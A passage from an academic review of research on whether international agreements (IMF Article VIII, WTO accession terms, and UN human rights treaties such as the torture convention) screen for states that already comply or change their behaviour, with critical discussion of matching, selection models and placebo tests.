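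For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins divided each country's history into six-year periods. In 66 of these, the state signed in the fifth year, which gave them four years of data before the year of signing and one year after it. Another 1,634 periods, in which the state did not sign, could serve as comparisons. They paired a signing period with a non-signing one only if payments had been restricted in the same number of the first four years of each, and the estimated probabilities of signing were similar.

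The measures of political will included whether the state had opened its capital account and whether it belonged to the world trade body. States with open capital accounts were about five times as likely to sign in a given year.

In the year of signing, signatories were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict than their counterparts (95 percent confidence interval -0.7 to 35.6), so the data are barely compatible with no effect. In the following year the difference was 24.2 points (3.9 to 43.1). Both intervals are wide because the method found counterparts for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. The number varies because the researchers filled in the missing data five times.

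Many signatories resembled no state that had not signed, so matching dropped them. The average estimated probability of signing was about 43 percent among all 66 signatories, compared with 2 percent for the comparison periods. In one of the matched sets, the average for the remaining signatories was 33 percent, so matching had removed the ones whose signature was easiest to predict. The remaining signatories had hardly reformed in advance. They restricted payments 70.5 percent of the time in the first year of the period and 65.9 percent of the time in the year before they signed.

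Von Stein's future signatories, by contrast, had fallen from 70 percent to 31 percent. Simmons and Hopkins mention the difference in a footnote as a reason to doubt that anticipatory change was as strong as she thought. It may also mean that the two studies describe different states. Von Stein's average includes the many governments that had opened their current accounts before signing and so had little or nothing left to change. The matched sample leans toward states that were still restricting payments just before signing. These are the most likely to be marginal states, and signing would probably make more difference to them.

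Matching therefore suggests that Article VIII was associated with a large change in some of the states that signed, perhaps a minority, but it can't show that the treaty caused the change. A new finance minister might decide to abolish exchange controls and notify the Fund of his country's acceptance in the same month. The matched country would have an identical record up to that point but no such minister, so the comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of his decision to the treaty. An open capital account or membership of a trade body indicates a government's general outlook, but not a decision it made that year.

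The Fund's entry test adds to the ambiguity. The Fund has generally not let members sign while they were restricting payments, so a state that restricted last year and signs this year has almost by definition just stopped. Part of the 17.7 points may therefore reflect states meeting the entry condition, and the record of restrictions does not show whether they abolished their controls in order to sign. The period studied also ends one year after signature, which is too soon to show whether the change lasted.

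Simmons and Hopkins propose that people who know the countries should check the matched pairs. This seems the most useful proposal in the exchange, because a few cases in which ministers discussed Article VIII before abolishing controls would be better evidence of anticipatory compliance than another regression.

### A later attempt to settle it

Braumoeller and colleagues thought both sides raised valid concerns about method, since matching leaves out hidden causes and the usual selection models make rigid assumptions about them. They propose a selection model that tries many shapes for the relationship between the hidden causes and keeps the one that fits best. In simulations with a hidden cause built in, matching was off from the true effect by 41 to 145 percent, the conventional selection model by 2 to 14 percent, and their flexible version by at most 7 percent.

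Braumoeller and his co-authors applied their method to Article VIII and estimated that signing made signatories 5.9 points less likely to restrict, on average, and would have made non-signatories 10.5 points less likely. They treat the 5.9 points as the constraining effect and the difference between the two groups as evidence of screening, since non-signatories would have had to change more. They conclude that Simmons was right that the commitment constrains states, and that von Stein was right that it screens them and roughly right about the size of the effect.

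The difference between 5.9 and 10.5 arises because their main coefficient is the same for every state, but its effect in percentage points depends on how likely a state would be to restrict without signing. In their model, signing multiplies the odds of restricting by about one-third. That would lower a 50 percent chance of restricting to about 25 percent, a 95 percent chance to 86 percent, and a 5 percent chance to just under 2 percent. Because states tend to keep doing what they did the year before, most are close to one end or the other in any given year. Non-signatories are usually near the top, where signing lowers the chance by about 9 points, while signatories are usually near the bottom, where it can fall by only a few points.

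The published figures are so far apart partly because each study averages over a different mixture of states. The same arithmetic weakens the evidence for screening in von Stein's sense. The raw data already showed that non-signatories start from a higher level of restriction, but her claim was that unmeasured causes which lead states to sign also make them comply. The new results support that claim less than the verdict suggests. For signatories, Braumoeller and colleagues found that unmeasured causes which favored signing went with more restriction later, the opposite of her result. Averaged over all observations, their estimated correlation was about -0.02, with an interval from -0.46 to 0.64. Ignoring unmeasured causes would have given 5.7 points for signatories instead of 5.9.

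Like von Stein's model, theirs needs a variable that affects restrictions only through signing. They use the share of members, worldwide and in the same region, that have already accepted Article VIII, and say that this condition "is clearly satisfied". Simmons's findings give reason to doubt this. She argues that governments compete with their neighbors for trade and investment, and in her analysis a signatory was much more likely to restrict payments when other countries in its region did. If neighbors that sign also keep their current accounts open, their example could discourage a state from imposing restrictions whether or not it signs.

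The more valuable finding by Braumoeller and his co-authors is probably that the effect lasts. They estimate a reduction of 5 to 10 points for a decade after signature, whereas Simmons's estimated effect faded after five years and von Stein's after one. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier studies counted time from a state's last restriction, restarting at zero if the state relapsed, while Braumoeller's team counted from signature. A modest effect that persists for ten years is hard to explain by the enthusiasm of the government that signed, which in many countries would have left office by then.

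### When a different government inherits the promise

An Article VIII commitment is permanent and outlasts the government that made it, which allows a more direct test of whether the commitment constrains states. Von Stein had concluded that the legal commitment appears to have little power to constrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. A change of government is one such change, because the Fund's officials assessed a particular set of ministers and their plans, and later ministers may never have wanted to sign.

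Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, studied what happens when control of the executive moves across the political spectrum. They used a matching algorithm that searches for the comparisons that make the two groups most alike. When power shifted from right to left, the constraining effect of Article VIII weakened but remained significant.

If Article VIII had only screened governments, its effect should have vanished once the government that signed was gone. The effect persisted but shrank, and the decline suggests that some of what earlier studies had called the treaty's effect was the preference of the governments that signed. A left-wing government that inherits a liberal currency rule is close to the ideal test of constraint in the sense that Simmons and Hopkins meant.

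As in any matching study, a hidden difference could explain the result. For example, the left may already have been more moderate in countries where the right was able to sign Article VIII. The finding also doesn't show what restrained the new government. It may have feared for its reputation with investors, as Simmons believes, or it may equally have faced importers and banks that were used to buying foreign currency freely and would have fought to keep that freedom with or without a treaty.

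## Joining the World Trade Organization on demanding terms

The IMF applied much the same informal test to every member that wanted to accept Article VIII, so researchers could only compare states that had accepted with states that had not. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the GATT, have admitted states on very unequal terms, which makes it possible to compare hard and easy entry to the same body. Until the end of 1994, Article XXVI 5(c) of the GATT let a former colony join without negotiating its trade policy, once the member that had ruled it sponsored it. Other applicants had to satisfy a working party, a committee of interested members, and in practice any member could block their entry. The WTO closed the colonial route in 1995 and required applicants to follow a wider set of rules. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera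 2012) reports that some governments joined within days without liberalizing trade at all, while others negotiated for more than a decade and had to liberalize a great deal.

### Growth after negotiated and automatic entry

Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, studied 42 developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001, of which 17 were former colonies that entered automatically and 25 negotiated. They compared each country's annual growth in income per person around the date of entry with its growth in earlier years, going back eight years before entry, and then compared that change with the change in other developing countries over the same period. Their regression includes fixed effects for country and year, which remove lasting differences between countries and shocks that hit all of them at once.

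In the raw data, 18 of the 25 negotiated entrants grew faster after joining than before, compared with 8 of the 17 automatic entrants. The table gives Tang and Wei's regression estimates of extra growth, in percentage points per year.

| Year, counted from entry | Automatic entrants | Negotiated entrants | Negotiated entrants, selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
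| 1 | -0.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | -1.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | -3.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | -0.3 |

The negotiated entrants' extra growth adds up to about 21 percentage points over the seven years, in line with Tang and Wei's conclusion that hard entry left an economy permanently about 20 percent larger. In the third year after entry, private investment's share of national income was also about 18 percent higher than before among negotiated entrants. Among automatic entrants it was 3 percent higher, a rise that could easily be chance.

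One strength of this comparison is that colonial history, rather than a government's willingness to reform, decided who was eligible for the easy route. Every eligible state used it except Algeria and Cambodia, which did not want to ask France for sponsorship. But colonial history is also linked to other differences between countries. The automatic entrants included Angola, Mozambique and several small Caribbean islands, while the negotiated entrants included China, Estonia, Jordan and Panama. These economies differed in many ways that could have made them grow at different speeds in the 1990s.

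The end of communism is the most obvious alternative explanation for the faster growth. Fourteen of the 25 negotiated entrants were moving away from central planning. Tang and Wei doubt that these economies were simply rebounding, since they joined at widely varying dates, on average 8.7 years after their change of regime. That is a fair answer on the timing of the recovery, but it doesn't address the baseline. For a country that joined in 1999, the comparison years are 1991 to 1996, which include the worst of the post-communist slump, so ordinary growth afterwards would look like an acceleration. When Tang and Wei separated the two groups, the countries without a communist past still grew significantly faster, but only in the first two years after entry.

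They also looked at 44 countries that joined between 1955 and 1989, when the GATT asked little of developing countries, and describe the effect on growth as much smaller and statistically insignificant. The contrast is weaker than they describe, because the estimate for the year after entry is 2.6 points for the early joiners and 2.5 for all the 1990–2001 entrants together. The early estimates are less precise, and they are smaller mainly in comparison with those for the negotiated entrants alone.

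### Did the reformers simply apply?

A government that has decided to open its economy may both apply to the WTO and grow faster, even if membership itself has no effect. Tang and Wei tried to separate the effect of membership from that of the decision to reform by using the long gap between application and entry, a median of 71 months for members that joined between 1995 and 2001. If the decision to reform explains all the extra growth, growth should pick up when the government applies and not increase further when it joins.

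Growth was about 2.5 points a year higher in the second and third years after application, but the gain then faded to nothing. It returned at 3.0 points in the year before entry and exceeded 5 points in each of the two years after. Tang and Wei add that applicants have little control over their date of entry. China's date, for example, depended largely on Mexico, the last member to sign a bilateral agreement with it.

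The second burst of growth is good evidence that something happened around the time of entry that had not happened at application. But the entry date may not have been independent of the applicant's own politics. Members sign when they are satisfied with the applicant's offer, and a government determined to reform can satisfy them sooner. Mexico may have been the last to sign with China, but it had no reason to sign until China's offer was good enough.

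Tang and Wei also ran a selection model, the kind of correction von Stein used for Article VIII. They found no significant evidence of hidden causes common to joining and growth, and concluded that selection had not driven their result. But in the last column of the table, the extra growth adds up to about 7 points instead of 21, and the estimates for the third year onwards could be due to chance. In another version, which also used tariff levels to predict membership, the total was about 13 or 14. The corrected regressions differ from the original in other ways too, so selection may not explain the whole drop. Still, a growth effect of 20 percent is at the top of the range their tables support.

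### Who gains most from promising?

Tang and Wei argue that hard terms raise growth partly because a treaty makes it harder for a government to reverse its reforms, so investors can rely on them. A government can also use the prospect of export markets to win over domestic opponents of reform. On this account, outside commitments should matter most where domestic institutions are weak. But weak governments might instead be the least able to carry out what they promised.

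To choose between them, Tang and Wei took the 15 countries in their sample that had joined since 1995 and counted the commitments listed in each working party's report. The median was 27. China had 147, so they excluded it from one version of the analysis. They rated each country's governance using World Bank indices of regulation and rule of law. Countries that made more commitments grew faster, and the link was stronger where governance was poor. Among the better-governed countries, Jordan and Lithuania, which made the most commitments, improved less than Latvia, Panama and Estonia, which made the fewest.

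The pattern fits the idea that an outside promise can partly replace good domestic institutions, but it rests on very few countries. Tang and Wei's groups contain five countries with poor governance and many commitments, four with poor governance and few, and six with good governance. Counting commitments also doesn't measure their depth. A promise to publish regulations counts as much as a promise to end state trading, and each counts the same whether or not the country was already doing what it promised.

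### Trade, and later estimates of growth

Allee and Scalera found a similar result for trade. They sorted members into early, automatic and rigorous entrants and collected data on how long each entry took, how many members could veto it, how many rounds of questions the applicant answered and what it conceded on tariffs and other barriers. In their main results, which cover all countries from 1950 to 2006, rigorous entry was associated with about 65 percent more total trade, while states that had done little or nothing to join gained no trade from membership. The gains were largest in the years right after entry.

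*WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini 2021), a WTO staff paper, repeated Tang and Wei's analysis on 32 newer members. It found that an economy was 30 percent larger five years after entry, and that the effect lasted beyond that. *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues 2024) shifted the focus from the date of entry to the negotiations, because most of the reforms have to be in place before a state can join. It used an index of negotiating progress for 36 economies that joined between 1995 and 2023, based on the timing of working party meetings and the number of issues that members raised and the applicant answered. Economies that made deeper commitments grew by an average of 5.2 percent during the negotiations, about 1.5 points a year faster than they otherwise would have.

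This is the most direct attempt to detect anticipatory compliance at the WTO. Brotto and his co-authors report that the result holds in further tests meant to rule out selection. But the index has a drawback, because it rises when an applicant answers questions quickly, and a government that wants to reform anyway will probably answer quickly.

### What entrants changed in law and policy

Strictly speaking, a screening or constraining effect concerns a government's conduct, such as whether it cut its tariffs, ended a monopoly or stopped subsidizing a favored industry. Income and trade are outcomes, and they can change for other reasons. Growth can rise because oil is expensive or a war has ended, and a government can carry out every promised reform and see no growth from it. Export figures can mislead too. *Taking Another Look at Policy Research on China's Accession* (2019), a World Bank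 working paper, put the effect of accession on China's real export growth between 1997 and 2005 at no more than 6 percentage points. The difference in growth rates between the four years before entry and the four years after was much larger, because the Asian financial crisis had held exports down before 2001 and the recovery from the American dot-com crash lifted them afterwards.

There is less evidence about policy itself. Many developing countries kept very high bound tariffs, the legal ceilings on their tariffs, after joining the GATT, so these ceilings often required no change. Tang and Wei cite earlier work by Subramanian and Wei that found no significant opening of trade among developing countries that joined in that period, whereas those that joined after the last GATT negotiating round traded about 30 percent more than the older developing members. The newer entrants' listed promises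 include dropping price controls, publishing privatization plans and letting any private company import. Brotto and colleagues mention that Viet Nam opened its accountancy market to foreigners on the day it joined, and that Russia kept some price controls after joining, which is allowed if the controls comply with WTO rules.

Nobody has a record of which promises entrants kept. Tang and Wei looked for one, and the closest source was the WTO's Trade Policy Reviews. WTO staff persuaded them that these reviews explain a member's policies and can't serve as a checklist of commitments met. Researchers can therefore measure how much a state promised and how much richer it became, but for most entrants they have to guess which promises were kept.

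According to Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, China's imports and exports together rose from 25 percent of national income when it applied in 1986 to 43 percent when it joined in December 2001. Members at first asked only for moderate reforms within a state-controlled economy, and negotiations went quickly until members suspended them after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. When talks resumed in 1992, members asked for much larger changes to trade and regulation, which delayed entry for nine more years.

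Some of the rise from 25 to 43 percent may therefore have come from changes China made to gain entry, but China had begun to open its economy before it applied. The ratio also rises without any change in tariffs when foreign demand grows or when factories import more parts to assemble for export. It indicates how open China was when it joined but does not establish the reason.

China made 147 commitments when it joined, covering transparency, judicial review, the uniform enforcement of laws and non-discrimination in commercial policy. Its commitments on state-owned enterprises went further than those of other members. The commitments were also enforceable. In 2004 the United States complained that China was breaching its terms of entry by refunding value-added tax to its own makers of integrated circuits, which taxed them more lightly than others. China agreed to stop the refunds. The obligation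 constrained China, which had not fully complied when it joined and changed its conduct afterwards, but the case concerned only one tax in one industry.

### Members that admitted their friends

If strict entry conditions only screen for states that already comply, states should open their markets first and join afterwards. Davis and Wilf tested this using the history of the GATT and WTO from 1948 to 2014. They recorded when each state became eligible, when it applied and how long its negotiations lasted, and examined what made states apply sooner.

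Political factors best predicted how early states applied. States applied earlier if they were democracies, voted like the United States in the UN General Assembly, or had more allies that were already members. A state at the upper quartile for voting with the United States was 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility than a state at the lower quartile. Openness to trade predicted early application in the simplest model, but the link was no longer significant once the model included the political measures. Among 80 states that had to negotiate, democracies and states that voted with the United States finished sooner, and openness again made no detectable difference.

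Individual entries follow the same pattern. The United States pressed other GATT members to admit Japan, which joined in 1955 without conceding much, and even offered its own tariff cuts to members that lowered tariffs on Japanese goods. South Korea joined in 1967 after only three meetings of its working party. Its government had worried about having to give up high tariffs and export subsidies, and applied after being assured that it could keep them. The United States dropped its demands on the car industry during the talks. Poland, which Washington hoped to draw away from the Soviet Union, joined the same year and kept its planned economy, promising yearly increases in imports from members instead of tariff limits. Bulgaria, which stayed close to Moscow, applied in 1986, but GATT did not act on its application until 1990. Iran applied in 1996, and the United States blocked the creation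 of a working party until 2005, when the Americans and Europeans allowed it as an inducement in the nuclear talks.

So the members of a trade organization were often screening for something other than trade policy. Davis and Wilf point out that this gives the organization more room to change its members, since a state that joins while still protectionist can still liberalize. But members that admit an ally on lenient terms also give up the leverage that might have changed it before it joined. In the terms of the ten-state model, they valued the ally's membership for its own sake and were willing to set the depth near zero to get it. Korea's later liberalization, for instance, did not result from what it had to do to join in 1967.

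Members have also demanded more from governments they distrusted. Davis and Wilf compared each applicant's record of voting with the United States to Allee and Scalera's data on how far its tariffs fell between the period before it applied and the year after it joined. States that voted more like the United States had cut tariffs by less, faced smaller working parties and made fewer commitments. This is direct evidence that harder terms went with larger tariff cuts, but it doesn't show when in that long interval the cuts came, or how many of them a government would have made without the WTO.

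UN votes are also hard to separate from economic outlook. Davis and Wilf tried another measure, how closely a state's votes match the liberal order led by the United States, and it too predicted early application. A government that votes this way may be more favorable to open markets, in which case its political alignment partly reflects the willingness to reform that selection models are meant to capture. Davis and Wilf say their evidence does not establish cause, and that seems right here.

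### Testing the WTO on torture and life expectancy

The placebo test by Chaudoin and colleagues bears directly on all these studies. In the analyses they re-ran, GATT or WTO membership appeared to reduce torture by 4.3 percent, lengthen life expectancy by about 2 percent and make a country 6 percent more likely to have a legislature. Membership of the endangered-species treaty seemed to cut infant mortality by 8 percent. Chaudoin and his colleagues don't believe that the treaty reduces infant mortality, and they suspect unobserved selection.

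Chaudoin and his colleagues applied several standard corrections for this, one at a time. The table shows how often membership was statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce a significant result 10 percent of the time.

| Correction | GATT/WTO | Endangered-species treaty |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 34% | 27% |
| All corrections removed | 44% | 35% |
| Country fixed effects | 29% | 36% |
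| Matching | 31% | 22% |
| Separate time trend for each country | 17% | 26% |
| Country and year fixed effects | 20% | 25% |

The corrections remove some false findings but create others. For GATT and WTO membership, matching removed 14 false findings and produced 12 new ones, while country fixed effects removed 14 and produced 8. Each correction deals with one kind of hidden difference, and if several kinds are present, removing one can make the estimate worse.

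Tang and Wei's main regressions use country and year fixed effects. With that correction, the test still found false effects about twice as often as it should. A low p-value doesn't rule out the problem either, since 25 of the 94 original analyses gave false findings that would have been significant at the 1 percent level. The test left out every outcome connected with trade, so it doesn't show that the findings on growth or trade are false. It shows that a significant coefficient on WTO membership, on its own, is weak evidence that the WTO had an effect.

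Comparing demanding with automatic entry is less vulnerable to hidden differences between states than comparing members with outsiders. If joiners in general did well because they were better governed or more outward-looking, automatic entrants should have benefited too, and in Tang and Wei's results they did not. A hidden difference could still explain the result, but it would have to be specific to the states that completed a demanding negotiation. Such a difference is plausible. In 1979 President López Portillo of Mexico broke off nearly completed talks to show his independence from the United States, and Mexico joined seven years later. Russia was still negotiating at the end of Tang and Wei's period and was one of their comparison countries. The states that entered on demanding terms are therefore the applicants that persisted, and the effort of negotiating for ten years signals how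 much a government wants to join and perhaps how much it wants to reform.

Chaudoin and his colleagues estimated how large such a hidden difference would need to be to explain the whole effect, as a ratio to the differences that researchers have measured. A ratio below 1 is a warning, because a hidden difference smaller than the measured ones could explain it. One of the placebo results was that WTO membership raises government revenue by 3.7 percent of national income. Its ratio was 0.72 when they used only the characteristics that theory links to joining. The result is probably spurious, especially since the WTO limits tariffs, which are a source of revenue.

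They then applied the method to Allee and Scalera's finding that rigorous entry raises trade by 65 percent. The ratio was 1.29 with all the controls and nearly 1.9 with only population, income and democracy, and they conclude that the finding is robust. This is the strongest result in favor of demanding entry terms at the WTO, and Davis and Wilf's work gives another reason to take it seriously. Friends of the United States got easier terms and probably traded more with the rich members anyway, so any bias from political alignment should make rigorous entry look less effective than it was.

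The ratio depends on what it is measured against, though. Population, income and democracy are fairly crude indicators of whether a government will open its economy and keep it open. It would be implausible for an unmeasured accident of geography to have nearly twice the effect of those three, but less so for a government's determination to liberalize, because a decade of negotiation selects for determined governments.

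## Human rights treaties that anyone may join

To join the UN Convention against Torture, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, or the UN convention on discrimination against women, a government only has to ratify the treaty. No one checks its compliance first, whereas a government joining the WTO had to satisfy a committee of existing members. Any difference between members and non-members at the time of joining must therefore come from the states' own choices about whether to join.

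Supervision after entry is light too. The torture convention requires members to make torture a crime, train their police and report periodically to a committee of ten experts. The committee can consider complaints from other governments only if the accused state has separately accepted Article 21, and complaints from individuals only if it has accepted Article 22. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that of 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted Articles 21 and 22. Other members also have little reason to retaliate, since a government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other countries.

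In the ten-state model, every state joins an organization that accepts promises without checking them. But of the 129 authoritarian regimes from the years 1985 to 1996 that Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) studied in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, 74 never signed the convention. So the states still sorted themselves somehow, and much of the research has been about how.

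### Members with worse records than expected

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years. Some of her average ratings are below, where lower is better. For the two regional treaties, the non-members are states that belonged to the regional organization but had not ratified the treaty.

| Treaty | Rating | Members | Non-members |
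|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of the torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| Civil and political rights covenant | Civil liberties, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Civil and political rights covenant | Fair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| American torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African human rights charter | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |

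Members of the worldwide treaties had somewhat better records than outsiders, though the difference was tiny for the torture convention. Only states that accepted the convention's Article 21, which brings some outside scrutiny, had much better torture records, and Hathaway suspects that their records were better to begin with.

She then ran regressions that controlled for war, economic development, democracy and the previous year's rating. Most of the worldwide treaties now made no detectable difference. Where she did find a difference, as with the genocide and torture conventions, members did worse than their circumstances predicted. Full democracies did better in some areas. For example, those that ratified the women's political rights convention had fewer men in parliament than expected. But those that ratified the torture convention had worse torture ratings than expected.

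These negative results are fragile. The torture result appears only when Hathaway leaves out the controls for lasting differences between countries, so it depends on comparing one country with another and would arise if states that torture are more inclined to join. The genocide result appears only with those controls in place.

Hathaway explains her findings by treating ratification as a way of taking a public position, much like a vote in a legislature. If foreign governments and activists reward the position and nobody checks the conduct, a government can ratify to relieve pressure for real change. Elsewhere she named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey as states that ratified the torture convention despite horrific documented abuses. She contrasts these treaties with Article VIII, where anyone can easily see whether a state is complying. But she could not rule out what she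 called a perverse selection effect, in which countries with worse practices are more likely to join, because she had not found the kind of variable a selection model needs to correct for it.

### Why would a government that tortures sign?

Vreeland found that democracies that did not torture ratified at the highest rates, as a screening account would predict. Among dictatorships, however, those that tortured more ratified at higher rates. On one of his two measures, no dictatorship free of torture ratified, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent.

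He attributes both the torture and the ratification to political parties. In a dictatorship that allows no rival parties, people know that dissent brings punishment, so few dissent and the police have less occasion to torture. Where several parties are legal, the limits on dissent are unclear, so some people overstep them and the regime tortures more. The parties also press for concessions, and joining the convention is easy for the regime to grant. In Cameroon, torture averaged 2.2 on Hathaway's scale from 1985 to 1991, and 4.4 after Paul Biya's government legalized parties in 1992. Benin legalized parties in 1990 and ratified in 1992.

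Hollyer and Rosendorff object that if the convention does not constrain dictators, the opposition has no reason to ask for it. They also point out that the link between torture and signing loses statistical significance only when Vreeland adds many other controls, and that its estimated size hardly changes. They think some dictators sign because they don't intend to comply and want their opponents to know it.

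In their model, a ruler and an opposition both want to hold office. Office is worth *C* to the opposition and *C* + *R* to the ruler. *R* lies between 0 and 1, and only the ruler knows its value.

1. The ruler learns *R*, which measures how badly he wants to stay.
2. He decides whether to sign the convention.
3. The opposition sees whether he signed and chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into removing him. At the same moment he chooses a level of repression, *t*.
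4. He survives with probability *t* / (*t* + *e*). If he falls and had signed, he also pays a penalty *P*.

The penalty is the risk a former ruler faces abroad. Members of the convention must prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on their territory, so a ruler who signs and later loses power has fewer safe places to go. A ruler still in office has little to fear from this rule.

Signing is therefore least risky for the ruler most likely to stay in power. A ruler who represses heavily and has a 10 percent chance of falling has an expected loss of a tenth of *P*, while one with a 40 percent chance has an expected loss of four-tenths. The opposition knows this, so it takes a signature as evidence of determination and reduces its efforts. For some values of *P*, every ruler above a certain level of *R* signs and no ruler below it does. This is again the logic of costly signals, but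 here the governments that send the signal are the ones least likely to keep the treaty.

If the penalty is too low, all rulers sign and the opposition learns nothing, and if it is too high, none sign. The range in between can be narrow. If office is worth 1.25 to the opposition, and therefore between 1.25 and 2.25 to the ruler, the model's equations imply that some rulers sign and others don't only when the penalty *P* is between about 0.02 and 0.10. That is at most 8 percent of what office is worth to the ruler who values it least. Signing changes the opposition's estimate of the ruler only slightly, so he won't risk much to do it.

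The model also predicts that repression rises in states that do not sign, compared with a world without the convention, because opponents see their rulers as weak and try harder to remove them. In states that sign, the opposition eases off, which lets the ruler repress less, but he also has more to lose if he loses power, which makes him repress more. The model does not determine which effect is larger. If the model is right, comparing members with outsiders is unreliable even when the two groups were identical beforehand, because the treaty has changed the outsiders as well.

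Hollyer and Rosendorff found that regimes that later signed were about 15 percentage points more likely than those that never did to be in the worst category of a three-point torture scale, a borderline statistically significant difference. Signatories also had about half the risk of losing power at any given time. For the second estimate, they counted a regime as a signatory if it ever signed, which could exaggerate the difference because rulers who last longer have more years in which to sign. They also ran year-by-year analyses, which can avoid this problem, and report that the result held across many specifications. They found suggestive evidence that opposition activity and torture both fell after regimes signed.

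The weakest part of the argument is probably the penalty. Its best illustration is the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In March 1999 the British Law Lords ruled that Spain could extradite him, but only for offenses committed after Britain had ratified the treaty. The regimes in the main sample made their decisions by 1996, before anybody had seen a former ruler face this penalty. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that rulers need only have thought it possible. Individual cases don't show which of the two explanations is right. Chad signed in 1995, while its government was torturing armed opponents, and several rebel groups made peace in 1997, as the signaling model predicts. But Chad had also legalized political parties in 1992, and Vreeland lists it as an example of his own explanation.

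### Selection that hides an effect

On either explanation, the dictatorships that joined were worse than those that stayed out, so the usual bias in treaty research is reversed. Suppose that, without the convention, the joiners would have scored 3.6 for torture and the others 3.0, and that joining lowers a state's score by 0.3. Members would then score 3.3 and outsiders 3.0, and a researcher might conclude that the convention had raised members' scores by 0.3 when it had lowered them by that amount. In the two-equation model that most studies use, the hidden causes *u* and *v* are negatively correlated and the estimate of the treaty's effect is too low. Von Stein's comparison with doctors applies here without her correction, because the worse states join, just as sick people take medicine.

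Among democracies, the best-behaved states still join first. When a study pools all regimes, the two selection biases partly cancel out, to an unknown degree. Researchers therefore need some measure of how willing each state was to commit.

Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, estimated each state's willingness to join treaties from those it had and had not joined, much as scholars of legislatures place politicians on a scale by their votes. He then matched states that joined a human rights treaty with states that had similar estimated willingness but did not join. He found clear evidence of selection, and after he accounted for it, the torture convention and the covenant had no significant effect, while the women's convention improved respect for women's rights.

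Lupu's method comes closer to measuring political will than matching on income or democracy does. But it still measures a general attitude to treaties, so a ruler who signs to frighten his opponents may get the same score as one who signs most treaties out of habit. The result for the women's convention makes sense if governments find it easier to change the law on employment or inheritance than to give up a tool they use to stay in power. The difference between the treaties would then be due to how hard each one is to comply with, though three treaties are too few to establish this.

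### Courts and movements at home

Without inspectors or retaliation, any constraint has to come mostly from inside the country. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) describes three ways this can happen. Ratification puts issues on the government's agenda that it might otherwise have ignored, gives lawyers a text to use in court, and makes it easier for activists to recruit supporters, because they can demand something the government has already promised. Simmons expects the effect to be largest in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of a stable democracy need the treaty less, and those of a stable autocracy have no independent courts and cannot safely organize. She accepts that some governments, which she calls false positives, ratify without meaning to comply.

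Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) studied the worst abusers in *Justice Lost* and, according to Hollyer and Rosendorff, found little or no effect. This is compatible with Simmons's account, which gives no reason to expect reform in those countries.

Chile and Egypt both ratified the torture convention in the 1980s, with different results. Pinochet's government ratified it in 1988. After the Spanish prosecution ten years later, Chilean courts began to accept cases against him despite the amnesty he had negotiated, and people eventually filed as many as 170 complaints. By then Chile was a democracy with working courts, and the pressure had come from judges abroad, so the 1988 ratification explains only part of the change. Egypt ratified in 1986 and told the UN committee that the convention was part of domestic law and police training. But torture there was common from 1988 to 1994 and prevalent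 in 1995, according to the ratings Vreeland used.

### Has the standard of judgment changed?

All these studies rely on ratings that researchers derive from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that the ratings are not comparable across years. Monitors look harder for abuse than they used to, look in more places, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. A country that treats its prisoners slightly better than it did thirty years ago can therefore receive the same rating or a worse one.

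Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a state's respect for human rights from published ratings, treating each as an imperfect measure. The model lets the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year but keeps the standard fixed for records of mass killing, which researchers compile afterwards and correct as evidence emerges. By this measure, respect for human rights has improved over the decades, and members of the torture convention have better records than non-members.

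Hathaway thought reporting error an unlikely explanation, partly because the State Department seemed to go easy on countries that had just ratified. The bias Fariss describes can arise however monitors treat new members. Both the number of members and the strictness of the reports grow every year, so a larger share of members' ratings than of non-members' comes from the strict years. Hathaway's regressions control for change over time, which should remove part of this bias. Vreeland's cases may have a related problem, since a country with legal opposition parties probably also has more people willing to talk to a foreign monitor. Some of the increase he found in Cameroon could come from outsiders hearing about more cases.

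Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, reply that the improvement comes almost entirely from the records of mass killing. They replaced the ratings for lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they let all the indicators count more equally, the trend disappeared. A decline in mass killing is little evidence of a decline in torture. So the claim that the torture convention is associated with more torture now looks doubtful, but the claim that it is associated with less depends on a disputed measure. Even an undisputed correlation between membership and less torture would not show whether the members had changed or had been better all along.

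### Clauses with a penalty attached

Some trade agreements do penalize abuse through binding human rights clauses, which let one side withdraw trade benefits if the other violates them. Hafner-Burton found in 2005 that repression fell in states bound by such clauses. Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, suspected that these states had selected themselves. A government that expects to violate a clause can usually get the same trade from an agreement without one, so the clauses should screen in the ordinary way, with only governments that expect to comply accepting them.

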